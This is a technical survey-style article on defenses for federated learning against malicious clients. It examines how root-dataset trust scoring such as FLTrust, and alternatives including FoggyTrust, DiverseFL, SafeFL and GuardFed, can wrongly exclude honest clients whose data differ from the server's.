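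Loss avoids most ties because it responds to small changes in confidence, but a few examples can dominate it. If an update lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.001 on one example out of 100, the average loss rises by 0.062. That would more than cancel an average improvement of 0.05 on the other 99 examples. The server can average out some of this noise by drawing new examples every round, as Zeno does. With a fixed root dataset, the same unusual examples influence the scores throughout training.

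### More examples from the same source

Enlarging the root dataset reduces these chance errors, but a larger sample from the wrong source still has the wrong features.

Suppose the server collects its root data at one hospital, and a model is 90% accurate on that data but 80% accurate on the clients' patients. The server's estimate of the model's accuracy on the clients' patients is then ten percentage points too high on average. The table combines this bias with the sampling error by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

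| Root examples from the hospital | Sampling error (points) | Bias (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 10 | 10.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 10 | 10.004 |

A hundred times more data hardly improves the estimate. The bias usually doesn't cancel when the server compares clients, because it differs between updates. An update from a client with patients similar to those at the server's hospital improves the model's results there more than an equally useful update from elsewhere does.

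The trust score behaves in the same way. In the two-camera toy example, adding more pictures from the root dataset's camera would make the score of a client with the other camera less noisy, but the score would settle at 0.2.

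## Why honest clients with unusual data lose weight

A low score shows that an update is inconsistent with the root data, but not why. The client may have photographs from an unfamiliar camera, or patients with a disease that the hospital running the server never sees. It may also be malicious. If the root data contain nothing like the client's examples, the server may be unable to distinguish an honest client from a malicious one.

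### Two clients with the same score

This example again uses the toy model with ten digits, at its first step and with a feature overlap of 0.5. The root dataset has equal numbers of every digit except four and seven, which are missing. An honest client has only sevens. A malicious client has the same images but labels them all as fours.

Both updates have a cosine of −0.20 with the root update, so FLTrust gives both clients a trust score of zero. A step of size 1 along either update raises the root loss by 0.063, so a loss score can't separate them either. Splitting the loss by class doesn't help, because the loss on each of the eight digits in the root data rises by the same amount under both updates. The root data has no fours or sevens, so the server can't measure the effect of swapping those two labels.

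The two clients can also get equal positive trust scores. If half of each client's data were correctly labeled and spread evenly across the other eight digits, and classes shared no features, both would score 0.33.

In *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, Rance and Svoboda (2025) argue more generally that the same update can be honest or malicious depending on the task. In their example, six clients learn the logical OR function, which returns 1 if either of two inputs is 1. Five of them hold only the inputs [1,0] and [1,1]. The sixth holds [0,1] and [1,1], so it alone can teach the model that [0,1] gives 1. But the five clients' data fit another task equally well: returning the first input. (The paper has "second", apparently a slip.) Under that task, [0,1] should give 0, and the sixth client's update would be an attack. A rule that uses only the updates can't accept this client in one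 case and reject it in the other.

A root dataset settles the matter if it contains [0,1] with the right label. A thousand examples of the other two inputs would not.

An attacker can also exploit this problem by giving one honest client extra weight. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes a mimic attack in which all malicious clients copy one honest client's update, so that update counts several times. With 5 of 25 clients malicious and non-IID digit data, accuracy was 37% under Krum and 64% under the median, compared with 93% under plain averaging. No test of a single update can catch this attack, with or without root data, because the copy is identical to an honest update.

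### How exclusion continues from round to round

A client with a trust score of zero has no effect on the model. Because its data didn't contribute to the latest change in the model, the client sends a similar update in the next round and gets a similar score.

The toy model shows that this can go on indefinitely. Suppose the root dataset and the accepted clients have nine digits in equal numbers, and one honest client has only sevens. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the model gives to "seven" when it sees another digit, and $\kappa$ the probability it gives to "seven" on real sevens. The inner product of the client's gradient and the root gradient is then

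$$-\tfrac{10}{9}\, s\,\varepsilon\,(1-\kappa)$$

This is negative in every round as long as the classes share features, so the client never gets any weight. Meanwhile, training on the other digits pushes down the probability of "seven" on all images, and the model gets worse at the client's data.

The client remains excluded even if the server lets it in once. If the server applies only this client's update in the first round, $\varepsilon$ rises from 0.10 to 0.15 because the model predicts "seven" more often. This counts as an error on the root data, and the client's cosine falls from −0.22 to −0.32.

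A few sevens in the root dataset change the outcome. If sevens make up a share $r$ of it, the client gets a positive trust score once

$$\frac{r}{1-r} > \frac{s\,\varepsilon}{1-\kappa}$$

At the start, this requires sevens to make up about 5.3% of the root data. The required share falls as the model learns the other digits, because $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With one seven among 100 root examples, the server stops excluding the client once the model gives "seven" a probability below about 2% on other digits. Under these assumptions, the server excludes a client temporarily if its class is rare in the root data and permanently if the class is missing.

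The loop also breaks if trusted clients have examples of the class that the root data lacks. In FLTrust's usual split, every client has some sevens. With no sevens in the root data and no feature overlap, clients rich in sevens get a trust score of 0.32 at the first step, and the others get 0.60. Sevens still make up 8% of the effective training data, compared with 10% under equal weights. Even if the clients rich in sevens got no weight, the model would still learn sevens from the other clients, but more slowly.

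Even when the server has examples of every class, a defense that looks only one round ahead may penalize honest clients with unusual data. Rance and Svoboda tested a defense in which the server measures how each client's model affects the accuracy gap between chosen groups, and rejects clients that widen it. Six clients learned the XOR function, and only one of them had the input [0,1]. Without the defense, every client reached 100% accuracy. With it, that client reached 75%, which is what a model scores if it gets only [0,1] wrong among the four inputs. Rance and Svoboda explain that new data may widen the gap before the model benefits from them.

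### How often root-based scoring rejects honest clients

*Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defenses against a backdoor attack, a targeted attack that works through a hidden trigger, with 100 clients, 30% of them malicious. FLTrust was the only defense that relied on clean server data. With non-IID clients, it typically caught 45% to 55% of the malicious clients, and the backdoor still worked on more than 92% of triggered images.

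Ye and colleagues say that FLTrust misjudges honest updates when the server's data differ a lot from a client's data. Their claim fits the toy model, but their experiments varied the clients' data and not the server's, so the results don't show how much of the misjudgment comes from the mismatch.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports milder results for FLTrust, which classified 75% to 89% of clients correctly under three attacks. This accuracy hardly changed as the clients' data became less alike. The two studies may not conflict. If 30% of clients are malicious, a rule that catches half of them and wrongly rejects a tenth of the honest ones still classifies about 78% of all clients correctly. Accepting every client would classify 70% correctly.

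A defense can catch nearly every attacker and still reject honest clients. *SMTFL* (2025) reports that its method found over 97.3% of malicious clients across different data distributions, but mistook more honest clients for attackers when the data were highly imbalanced.

The most direct measurement for FLTrust comes from *martFL*, where a data marketplace using FLTrust bought far fewer updates from honest providers once the root data were biased. It is less clear which providers were rejected. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) tests a defense that uses a shared validation set. The defense kept fewer honest clients when class skew was severe, but here too, the acceptance rates don't show whether clients with small or highly skewed datasets accounted for most of the rejections.

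Cao and colleagues report the overall error in their bias-probability experiments, which can stay low even when the model fails on one class. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) shows this problem on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class has ten times as many examples as each of the others. The model got 86% of that class right, but its accuracy averaged over classes was 52%, and an attack lowered this average to 27%.

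Ye and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which each honest client had images of a single class and the attackers gave false labels to unusual images. Eight of the nine defenses failed, including FLTrust. In FLShield, which has clients test each other's models, the malicious clients even looked better than the honest ones. The global model had learned little from the honest clients, whose updates conflicted, and more from the attackers, whose updates agreed with each other. Only FoolsGold succeeded. It penalises clients with similar updates, and Ye and colleagues note that attackers could evade it by adding noise.

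### Who loses weight when rules compare clients

More is known about which clients lose influence under rules that compare updates with one another and use no root data. In *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted honest gradients from 100 non-IID clients on CIFAR-10, without an attack. Many of the gradients formed a dense group away from the average of all honest gradients. Rules that trust this group therefore pull the model away from the average and give outlying honest clients less weight or none. An attacker who hides in the group strengthens the effect.

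Root-based scoring does not necessarily have this bias, because a representative root dataset gives an estimate of the average itself, wherever the dense group lies. But if the server collects its root examples from the same population as the dense group, the scoring will favour that group too.

Robust aggregation can keep a model from learning entire classes even when every client is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a digit dataset in which each class was rarer than the one before, and split the data by class over 20 clients. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. They write that accuracy below 90% corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits. In Rance and Svoboda's OR example, which also had no attacker, Krum and the trimmed mean both rejected the sixth client. The resulting accuracy was 92% overall but 50% on that client's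 data.

The pattern is less uniform among real hospitals. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) measured each hospital's influence in three medical datasets with four to six participants. Most rules gave the least influence to the hospital whose updates were furthest from the rest, which was not always a small one. In the heart disease dataset, it was a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients, which got about half of an equal share under the median. In the skin image dataset, it was the largest centre, which had 53% of the data and also got about half of an equal share.

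Clients with less influence did not always get worse results. Switching from plain averaging to the median raised accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 69.8% on the heart data, but lowered it at the worst-served centre from 43.8% to 37.1% on the skin images. These tests used linear models, and the heart result is based on four hospitals.

### The fairness dispute

Critics object that robust aggregation suppresses contributions from minorities. Clients with the rarest data have the most to add to the model, but they are also the most likely to look suspicious. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists what a client can lose if it is falsely accused, including its reputation, payments and a place in future projects. It recommends that developers consider whether excluding a legitimate client would do more harm than missing an attacker.

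The usual reply is that limiting attackers, who can also harm minorities, requires some loss of influence. Rance and Svoboda, although critics, provide evidence for this. They designed an attack that makes the model accurate for some groups at the expense of others. With one malicious client among ten and no defense, the attack widened the gap between the chosen CIFAR-10 classes and the rest by 85 percentage points. With Krum or the trimmed mean, the gap widened by about 6 points. Without an attack, these two defenses widened the gap between common and uncommon groups in their census data by less than 2 points. That effect is small, but the OR example shows that it can be much larger on other data, and Rance and Svoboda argue that it is hard to predict where.

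Malkani's experiments allow a rough comparison of the two mistakes, excluding an honest hospital and including a malicious one. Malkani trained models with a large hospital participating honestly, participating maliciously, and absent. The table uses the results for plain averaging with equal weights. It shows the remaining honest hospitals' losses in points of each dataset's accuracy measure. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the probability of malice above which exclusion does less harm on average.

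| Hospital or region | Loss if it is honest and excluded | Extra loss if it is malicious and included | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland (heart disease) | 8.2 | 7.2 | 53% |
| Hungary (heart disease) | 12.8 | 3.0 | 81% |
| Northeast (breast cancer) | 3.8 | 18.8 | 17% |
| Largest centre (skin images) | 10.6 | 8.5 | 55% |

In three of the four cases, the server would have to think the hospital more likely malicious than honest before excluding it. The comparison covers only very large participants, whose absence harms the others a lot, and it omits the excluded hospital's own patients. When a hospital was left out, accuracy on its own patients fell by up to 34 points in the heart data and up to 42 points on the skin images.

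How much weight honest clients with unusual data lose also depends on the defense's rule. *FUSE* (2026) measures what share of the highest-loss fifth of honest updates each defense rejects. A defense based on update length rejected 22% to 36% of them and caught 61% to 69% of the malicious updates. The paper's own method rejected at most 10% and caught at least 86%. Neither defense screens clients against root data, but the results show that a defense doesn't have to reject more honest outliers to catch more attackers.

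Karimireddy and colleagues use bucketing, which averages updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule. With the median as that rule, groups of two raised accuracy on the unevenly distributed digits from 80.4% to 95.6%. But one malicious update corrupts its whole group's average. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that groups of $s$ can multiply the malicious share by $s$, and that an unlucky grouping may not make the inputs any more alike.

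### Limits when honest clients differ

Better rules can't remove the price entirely. Let $\delta$ be the share of malicious clients, and let $\zeta^2$ limit the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any training algorithm there are cases in which the expected squared gradient of the final model is at least a constant times

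$$\delta\,\zeta^2$$

More training doesn't lower this limit, as a simple example shows. Suppose 100 clients train a single parameter $x$, and each client's loss is $(x-a)^2/2$, where $a$ is 0 for 80 clients and 1 for the other 20. The best $x$ is 0.2 if all the clients are honest and 0 if the 20 are malicious. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any value it chooses will be at least 0.1 from the best one in at least one case.

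The theorem assumes that the server learns only from the clients. With representative root data, the server can tell the two cases apart, because a fifth of the examples would come from the second group if it were honest. The chance that 20 random examples include none from that group is about 1%. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, the chance is 82%, so the server usually couldn't tell the cases apart. If the root data come only from the majority, they look the same in both cases however many examples the server has, and the limit still applies.

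This fits the guarantee from Shestakov and colleagues, in which mismatch causes the permanent error. With trusted data, the limit therefore depends on mismatch instead of on attackers and differences among clients. Karimireddy and colleagues mention earlier methods that completely overcame differences among clients, but those methods gave the server the entire training set.

They also prove that the limit disappears, even without server data, if a single model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. Large neural networks often come close. The honest gradients then shrink together during training, and attackers stand out more and more. The proof requires the differences among honest gradients to shrink in step with the average gradient and to be small enough given the share of attackers. It also requires an aggregation rule that stays close to the honest average. A rule that keeps giving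 zero weight to the only client with sevens doesn't meet that requirement, even if the network is large enough to learn them.

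## Making the root data match the clients better

A server can reduce mismatch by correcting the class proportions of its root data, keeping separate root data for different groups of clients, asking clients for samples, or generating artificial examples. The first three methods usually require the server to know something about client data that federated learning is meant to hide from it.

### Balancing the classes

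A server that collects its own root data can take the same number of examples from every class. If it already has a lopsided dataset, it can reweight the examples by multiplying the loss on each example of class $c$ by $\pi_c/r_c$, where $r_c$ is the class's share of the root dataset and $\pi_c$ is the share it should have.

Suppose 80 of 100 root examples come from class 1 and the other 20 come from nine other classes. To balance the classes, the server weights each class 1 example by 0.125 and every other example by 4.5. On average, the root update then has the same direction as one from balanced data. However, 20 examples now carry 90% of the weight, so by the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the reweighted dataset is worth only about 25 equally weighted examples. Reweighting also can't restore a class with no examples, and a dataset like this one has about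 a 64% chance of missing at least one class.

Equal class shares are also the wrong target if the clients' pooled data are unbalanced. The server could ask clients for their class counts, but malicious clients can lie. If a fifth of the clients falsely report that they hold only ones, and all clients report equal amounts of data, the estimated share of ones rises from 10% to 28%.

Even a perfect match to the pooled data doesn't match individual clients. In the toy model, a client with only one of $M$ equally common classes gets the following trust score from a balanced root dataset at the first step:

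$$\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{M}}$$

Here $s$ is again the feature overlap between classes. With ten classes, each honest client's score is 0.32 without overlap and 0.22 with an overlap of 0.5. Balancing keeps the honest clients' weights equal because they all get the same score, but attackers get a larger share of the weight because that score is low. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and each has a trust score of 0.5, they get 28% of the weight with ten classes and no overlap, compared with 11% if the honest clients scored 1. With 100 classes, the honest clients score only 0.10, and the attackers get 56%.

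Loss scores have a similar weakness. Kritharakis and colleagues gave their server balanced data, yet random noise reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to the level of guessing when the clients' data were strongly skewed.

### A root dataset for each group

FoggyTrust, which Rassou and Gonzalez proposed in 2026, replaces the single root dataset with one for each group of similar clients. Each group sends its updates to an intermediate server, called a fog node. The fog node applies FLTrust with its own root dataset and sends the combined update to the global server, which averages the updates from all groups. If there are $K$ equally large groups and group $k$ has root update $g_0^{(k)}$, the global update is

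$$g=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \frac{1}{\sum_{i\in k}TS_i}\ \sum_{i\in k}TS_i\,\frac{\|g_0^{(k)}\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

where each trust score compares a client with its own group's root update.

In the toy model with FLTrust's usual split, a balanced root dataset gives honest clients a trust score of 0.60. A root dataset with the group's class proportions raises it to 1. If two of the ten clients in each group are attackers with a trust score of 0.5 in both cases, their combined share of the weight falls from 17% to 11%.

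Rassou and Gonzalez also tested two alternatives to plain averaging on the global server. FedAdam adapts the global step size during training, and SCAFFOLD adds correction terms to keep local training from drifting away from the shared goal.

The benchmark tests used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Half of each client's data came from one class, and Rassou and Gonzalez grouped the clients by that main class, ten to a group. Each group had 100 root examples with the same class proportions as its clients. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

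| Attack | MNIST: FLTrust | MNIST: FoggyTrust | Fashion-MNIST: FLTrust | Fashion-MNIST: FoggyTrust | CIFAR-10: FLTrust | CIFAR-10: FoggyTrust | CIFAR-10: FoggyTrust with SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 96.3 | 89.0 | 88.9 | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| Label flipping | 94.9 | 94.8 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 52.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Krum | 93.9 | 93.7 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 32.1 | 48.4 | 49.2 |
| Trim | 92.0 | 95.3 | 89.5 | 87.9 | 32.6 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
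| Scaling | 93.9 | 96.0 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 50.4 | 52.1 | 55.6 |

On CIFAR-10, FoggyTrust with plain averaging gained 16 points under the Krum attack and 19 under the Trim attack, but lost almost 3 under label flipping. On MNIST, it gained 3 points under the Trim attack and lost slightly under label flipping and the Krum attack. On Fashion-MNIST, the two methods were never more than 1.6 points apart. FLTrust did slightly better there under the Trim attack than without an attack, and Rassou and Gonzalez acknowledge that training noise may partly explain such small differences.

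FoggyTrust's large gains on CIFAR-10 come from a comparison with an unusually weak FLTrust baseline. Cao and colleagues reported 82% accuracy for FLTrust without an attack and at least 80% under attack. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, FLTrust reached 81% without an attack and 74% under the Trim attack, even with 30% of the clients malicious. Rassou and Gonzalez's version reached only 53% without an attack and 33% under attack. They could not reproduce the original accuracy and suspect that the original work used an undisclosed starting point or preprocessing step. FoggyTrust might gain much less over an FLTrust baseline as accurate as those in the other two studies.

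### Known groups and more root data

FoggyTrust also had an advantage in these tests because Rassou and Gonzalez knew each client's main class and used it to form the groups and choose their root data. A real server would have to rely on something like location, which may not separate clients as neatly. In the wildlife test, where the groups were regions, FoggyTrust did worse than plain averaging.

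The second advantage was more root data. Ten groups with 100 examples each had 1,000 in total, while FLTrust had 100. When 100 examples were divided among the ten groups, MNIST accuracy was only 0.7882 without an attack and 0.7840 under the Scaling attack. FLTrust reached 0.9522 and 0.9386 with the same total amount of root data.

Ten examples can't represent a group well. If half come from the main class and the rest from the other nine, an average of five of those nine are missing. The model can also fit so few examples quickly, which makes the root update short and limits the size of every step in that group. Rassou and Gonzalez describe the result as slower convergence, which fits this explanation, although they did not measure the length of the root updates.

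The results therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from matching each group. Testing FLTrust with 1,000 representative root examples would help separate the effect of matching from the effect of having more root data. On MNIST, the extra data would probably not help FLTrust much, since Cao and colleagues found little improvement beyond 100 examples. They didn't vary the root dataset size on CIFAR-10, where FoggyTrust made its largest gains.

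The amount of root data needed also grows with the number of groups. Fifty groups at 100 examples each would require 5,000 examples, and the server would have to know what kind each group needs.

### Attackers who dominate a group

Smaller groups make each honest client more important, because a low trust score means little influence only if other clients have higher ones.

Suppose ten attackers each have a trust score of 0.01 and 90 honest clients each have a score of 0.60. In FLTrust, the attackers would have about 0.2% of the total weight. If they fill one of FoggyTrust's groups, they have all of that group's weight and a tenth of the weight in the global average. Their updates still have to point within 90 degrees of the group's root update, but can be almost perpendicular to it.

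The group's clean root data also limit the length of its update, so a group controlled by attackers cannot overwhelm the others as long as the groups' root updates are similar in length. Attackers who fill two of ten groups would have about 20% of the weight.

If 20 malicious clients are spread at random among 100, a given group of ten has a 2.5% chance of containing at least five of them, and the chance that at least one of the ten groups does is roughly one in four. Attackers who can choose their group by reporting a false location could gather in one deliberately. Rassou and Gonzalez do not specify how the malicious clients were distributed in their experiments, so the results don't show how FoggyTrust performs when attackers dominate a group.

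Rassou and Gonzalez attribute the weaker results under label flipping to small groups of clients. Updates from wrongly labelled data can look plausible and resemble each other, and errors in the trust scores do more harm with ten clients than with a hundred.

One possible safeguard is to replace the average over groups with a robust rule such as the median. But the groups differ by design, so this would bring back the original problem of telling unusual honest updates from poisoned ones. For future work, Rassou and Gonzalez suggest learned groups, which would group clients by their updates. This carries a similar risk, because attackers who send similar updates could end up in a group of their own.

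### A reference for each client

The finest grouping gives each client its own reference. DiverseFL, a defense described in *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020), does this with a small sample of each client's data. Before training begins, each client shares a random sample with the same label proportions as its full dataset. For instance, a client with 300 images of the digit five and 33 of every other digit could share nine fives and one image of each other digit.

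The client sends this sample once to a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the server's hardware that the server's operator cannot look into. In each round, the environment trains the current global model separately on each participating client's sample to produce a "guiding update" for that client. The defense marks a client as faulty if its actual update differs too much from its guiding update, using a test with three adjustable parameters.

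This approach handles both class mismatch and feature mismatch because the reference comes from the client's own data. In the toy model, the update from an honest client with only sevens had a cosine of −0.20 with the update from a root dataset that lacked fours and sevens. Its cosine with the client's own guiding update would be 1, apart from sampling noise. Data from hospitals with different scanners would not need to resemble each other or a central dataset.

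However, DiverseFL measures whether a client is consistent with the sample it shared, and a malicious client can poison both. The attacker in the earlier example labels sevens as fours. If it shares correctly labelled sevens and then trains on the false labels, the cosine is −0.11 in the toy model, so a direction test can catch it. If it also mislabels the sample, the cosine is 1 and the attack passes the test.

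*Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* presents the method mainly as protection against software and hardware faults during training. A client that breaks down or is taken over by an attacker after sharing its sample had no reason to share a misleading one. But a client that is malicious from the start can choose the sample used as its own reference.

A poisoned sample still restricts the attacker somewhat. In the Trim attack, the attacker bases its updates on what other clients send, but those updates would have to stay close to the guiding update from a fixed sample. An attacker who trains on false labels doesn't face this restriction.

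The protected area could check the samples before using them, for example by comparing their labels with a trusted model's predictions. But a trusted model that has never learned sevens can't confirm that their labels are correct. The check would work better for common classes, though the root data are more likely to cover those already.

DiverseFL also weakens the privacy protection of federated learning, because raw examples leave the client. The operator can't see the samples or the guiding updates if the hardware protection works, but hospitals or phone users may still refuse to share any records. The method also takes more computing than FLTrust. With 100 participating clients, the server computes 100 reference updates per round instead of one.

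### Synthetic data from earlier models

A server can construct artificial examples instead of collecting real ones. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* proposes SafeFL, which builds its reference data from changes in the global model early in training. These synthetic data only need to make honest and malicious models behave differently, so they don't have to look like the clients' data. *Self-Driven Entropy Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning* also avoids the need for closely related server data by using a random public dataset.

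SafeFL starts with 25 or 30 rounds of training, depending on the dataset. In each round, the server sorts the clients' models into clusters, assumes the largest cluster is honest and averages only the models in it. It saves the resulting global models $w^1, w^2, \dots$ and then creates 100 synthetic examples with inputs $X$ and labels $Y$.

To improve these examples, the server picks a saved model $w^\alpha$ at random and trains it on the synthetic data for $\Delta$ steps. It then compares the result $\hat w$ with the model that the clients actually reached $\Delta$ rounds later and adjusts the synthetic inputs and labels to reduce

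$$\|\hat w(X,Y)-w^{\alpha+\Delta}\|^2$$

In the experiments, $\Delta$ was 15, and the server repeated this procedure 5,000 to 10,000 times. Training on the finished examples should change the model in roughly the same way as training on the accepted clients' data did.

The synthetic data can therefore reflect the clients' class proportions without the server knowing them, but only for clients in the accepted clusters. If the clustering leaves out the only client with sevens, the saved models will contain little information about sevens, so the synthetic data will too. SafeFL creates the data only once, so that client may continue to look suspicious for the rest of training. This prediction follows from the method, but the paper does not test a class that only one client has.

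After creating the data, the server uses it to measure the loss of each client's model. SafeFL has two versions. SafeFL-ML rejects clients whose loss is above the median and gives more weight to those with lower losses. SafeFL-CL clusters the losses and keeps the largest cluster.

### SafeFL's results

The experiments used five image datasets, with 30% of clients malicious by default. SafeFL-CL classified 94% to 100% of clients correctly under six main attacks and 98% to 100% without an attack. FLTrust classified only 75% to 89% correctly without an attack, so it wrongly rejected 11% to 25% of honest clients. When each CIFAR-10 client had only three classes, SafeFL-CL still classified 92% to 99% of clients correctly under the six attacks.

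The results for SafeFL-ML are hard to reconcile with its rule, which rejects every client whose loss is above the median, or about half of them. The rule should therefore classify only about 50% of clients correctly without an attack, and at most 80% when 30% of clients are malicious. The paper reports 92% to 99% without an attack and 87% to 100% with one. These figures would be possible only if many clients had exactly the median loss, which is unlikely.

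The paper also seems to have swapped the labels on its error rates for honest and malicious clients. In one test, it reports that FLTrust has a false positive rate of 60%, a false negative rate of zero and an overall accuracy of 82%. If FLTrust had rejected 60% of the honest clients, its accuracy would have been 58%. Missing 60% of the malicious clients would give the reported 82%. For SafeFL-CL, the swap matters little because both rates are at most 10%.

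A later comparison was much less favourable to SafeFL. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, tested several methods on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, with 10% to 40% of the clients malicious. SafeFL was the weakest of the existing methods, and its detection accuracy was below 70% for most attacks when few clients were malicious. The median version's rule limits accuracy to at most 60% with 10% malicious clients and 70% with 20%, which would explain much of this result if the comparison used that version.

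SafeFL's training setup may also have made detection easier. Each client takes one gradient step per round on a small batch, so honest models stay close to the global model and to each other. Models trained for many steps per round would differ more, and their losses on the synthetic data could vary more.

### Whether attackers can distort the synthetic data

With SafeFL, the server doesn't have to collect root data, but attackers can influence the reference. If attackers get into the largest cluster during the first rounds, their updates help shape the models the server uses to build its synthetic data.

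Honest clients can form the majority without forming the largest cluster. Suppose 70 of 100 clients are honest but split into three clusters of 23 or 24 because their data differ, while 30 attackers send nearly identical updates. The attackers then form the largest cluster, so the server averages only their models. The synthetic data would reproduce the attack, and malicious clients could then score well against that data.

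The SafeFL experiments provide some evidence that early clustering matters. The standard version uses K-means in the first rounds. When the researchers replaced it with mean-shift and left the later clustering unchanged, detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95–100% to 72–83%. Accepting every client would have given 70%. The errors could come from malicious clients in the selected cluster, honest clients left out of it, or both.

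SafeFL-CL's detection accuracy also depends on the amount of synthetic data. Under a combination of the Trim attack and a distributed backdoor attack, increasing the number of synthetic examples from 10 to 150 raised accuracy from 72% to 98%. Unlike real root data, extra synthetic examples require only computing time and storage, which was at most 22.4 GB.

SafeFL's paper also checks whether the synthetic data make the model unfair. It treats odd-numbered and even-numbered CIFAR-10 classes as two groups and finds that SafeFL is about as fair as plain averaging without an attack. The paper describes one of the two test settings as extreme heterogeneity, but that setting uses $q=0.1$, which gives every client the same distribution when there are ten classes. Only the other setting, with three classes per client, tests strongly skewed data.

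The paper acknowledges that keeping a series of global models may reveal information about clients, and suggests that clients add noise to their models before sending them. However, even without an attack, a noise level of 2 lowered the accuracy of plain averaging from 0.85 to 0.70.

### Synthetic data from the server's own sample

GuardFed, the defense from Li and colleagues that combines direction and fairness, generates its synthetic data from the server's small sample, without using client updates. The tasks use tables of personal records to predict whether defendants will reoffend (COMPAS) and people's income (Adult).

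GuardFed generates the records with a Gaussian copula, a method that separates the distribution of each column from the relationships between columns. It works in four steps:

1. The server replaces each value with its rank in the column, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. It converts the ranks to values on a normal distribution.
3. It measures how the converted columns vary together and draws new records with the same relationships.
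4. It reverses the first two steps to turn the new records into ordinary values.

The server generates the synthetic records without using client models, so poisoned models cannot distort them. For the same reason, the records add no information about the clients' data. If a group makes up 10% of the clients' records but only 3% of the server's sample, it will make up about 3% of the synthetic records too. A category missing from the sample will usually be missing from the synthetic records as well.

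Artificial data can also have less variety than you would expect from the number of images. In the EMNIST server data from Mai and colleagues, for example, the 20 images of each class showed the same character at five angles and in four sizes. Using more angles and sizes would have produced more images without adding new handwriting.

GuardFed reweights its records as well, to reduce discrimination in the reference model. A record with sensitive attribute $a$ and label $y$ gets the weight

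$$w=\frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}$$

Suppose half of the server's records belong to women and 30% of all records have a high income, but women with a high income make up only 10% of the total. Their weight is $0.5\times0.3/0.1=1.5$. This raises their share to 15%, so women and men have high incomes equally often in the weighted data. The overall share of high incomes remains 30%, because the formula changes how labels are distributed between groups but not how common each label is, so it can't correct class mismatch. If the clients' data contain the original inequality, reweighting can make the reference less like the clients' data. This is deliberate, because the method is meant to produce a fairer model.

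GuardFed was clearly fairer than FLTrust in the experiments. On COMPAS, the gap in true positive rate between groups was 0.004 to 0.055 with GuardFed and 0.103 to 0.240 with FLTrust. GuardFed's accuracy was also 1 to 2.7 points higher. But the median rule, which uses no server data, came within about half a point of GuardFed's accuracy in every COMPAS setting. On Adult with skewed clients, GuardFed's accuracy ranged from 0.7 points below FLTrust's to 0.8 points above it.

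Li and colleagues also increased the server data from 1% of the dataset, all of it real records, to 10%, and both accuracy and fairness improved. Under one attack on Adult, going from 4% to 10% reduced the difference between groups from about 0.07 to 0.01. If all the additional records were synthetic, they contained no new information about the clients, so the benefit probably came from steadier training and evaluation. The real records came from the same dataset as the clients' data, and the experiments did not test an unrepresentative server sample.

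### Updating the reference during training

All of these methods use fixed reference data for most or all of training. FoggyTrust's root datasets stay the same, and clients in DiverseFL share their samples only once. GuardFed generates its records before the first round, and SafeFL generates its data after the early rounds. Mai and colleagues also left their server's imperfect data unchanged to test how useful it was.

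Fixed root data can become outdated, as in Choi and colleagues' example of hospitals whose patients change. Regularly replacing some of it would help gradually. If the server replaces a random tenth of its examples every month, half of them will be newer than the change after about seven months.

The risks of updating the root data depend on where the new examples come from. If trusted staff collect them, malicious clients can't tamper with them, but the staff need to know what has changed. DiverseFL could ask clients for new samples, which would help honest hospitals with new patients but would also let a client that has since become malicious replace its clean sample with a poisoned one.

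SafeFL could rebuild its synthetic data from more recent global models without asking anyone for examples. However, those models would depend on which clients SafeFL had accepted using the old synthetic data. An honest client whose data were missing from the first synthetic dataset could remain excluded from every later one. An attacker who passed the filter could also influence each new dataset a little more than the last.

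## Scoring rules that rely less on the root data

A server that can't get better root data can use a scoring rule that relies less on them. Some rules combine root scores with other evidence, and others use no root data. All of them require the server to put more trust in something else, usually the clients.

### Mixing root scores with agreement among clients

FLEST, a modification of FLTrust from 2023, gives each client two scores. The trust score $TS_i$ is the same as in FLTrust. For the confidence score, the server sorts the client updates into ten groups with the clustering method K-means and assumes that the largest cluster is honest. If $\bar g$ is the average update in that cluster, the confidence score is

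$$CS_i=\max\left(0,\ \cos(g_i,\bar g)\right)$$

The server then mixes the two scores and uses the result as the client's weight:

$$STS_i=\gamma\,TS_i+(1-\gamma)\,CS_i$$

The trust ratio $\gamma$ changes from round to round. FLEST's designers distinguish four patterns of trust scores:

| Trust scores in a round | Interpretation | Trust ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All high | Representative root data, no attackers | High |
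| Most high, the rest low | Slightly biased root data or a few attackers | High |
| Most low, the rest high | Strongly biased root data | Low |
| All low | Root data of no use for scoring | Low |

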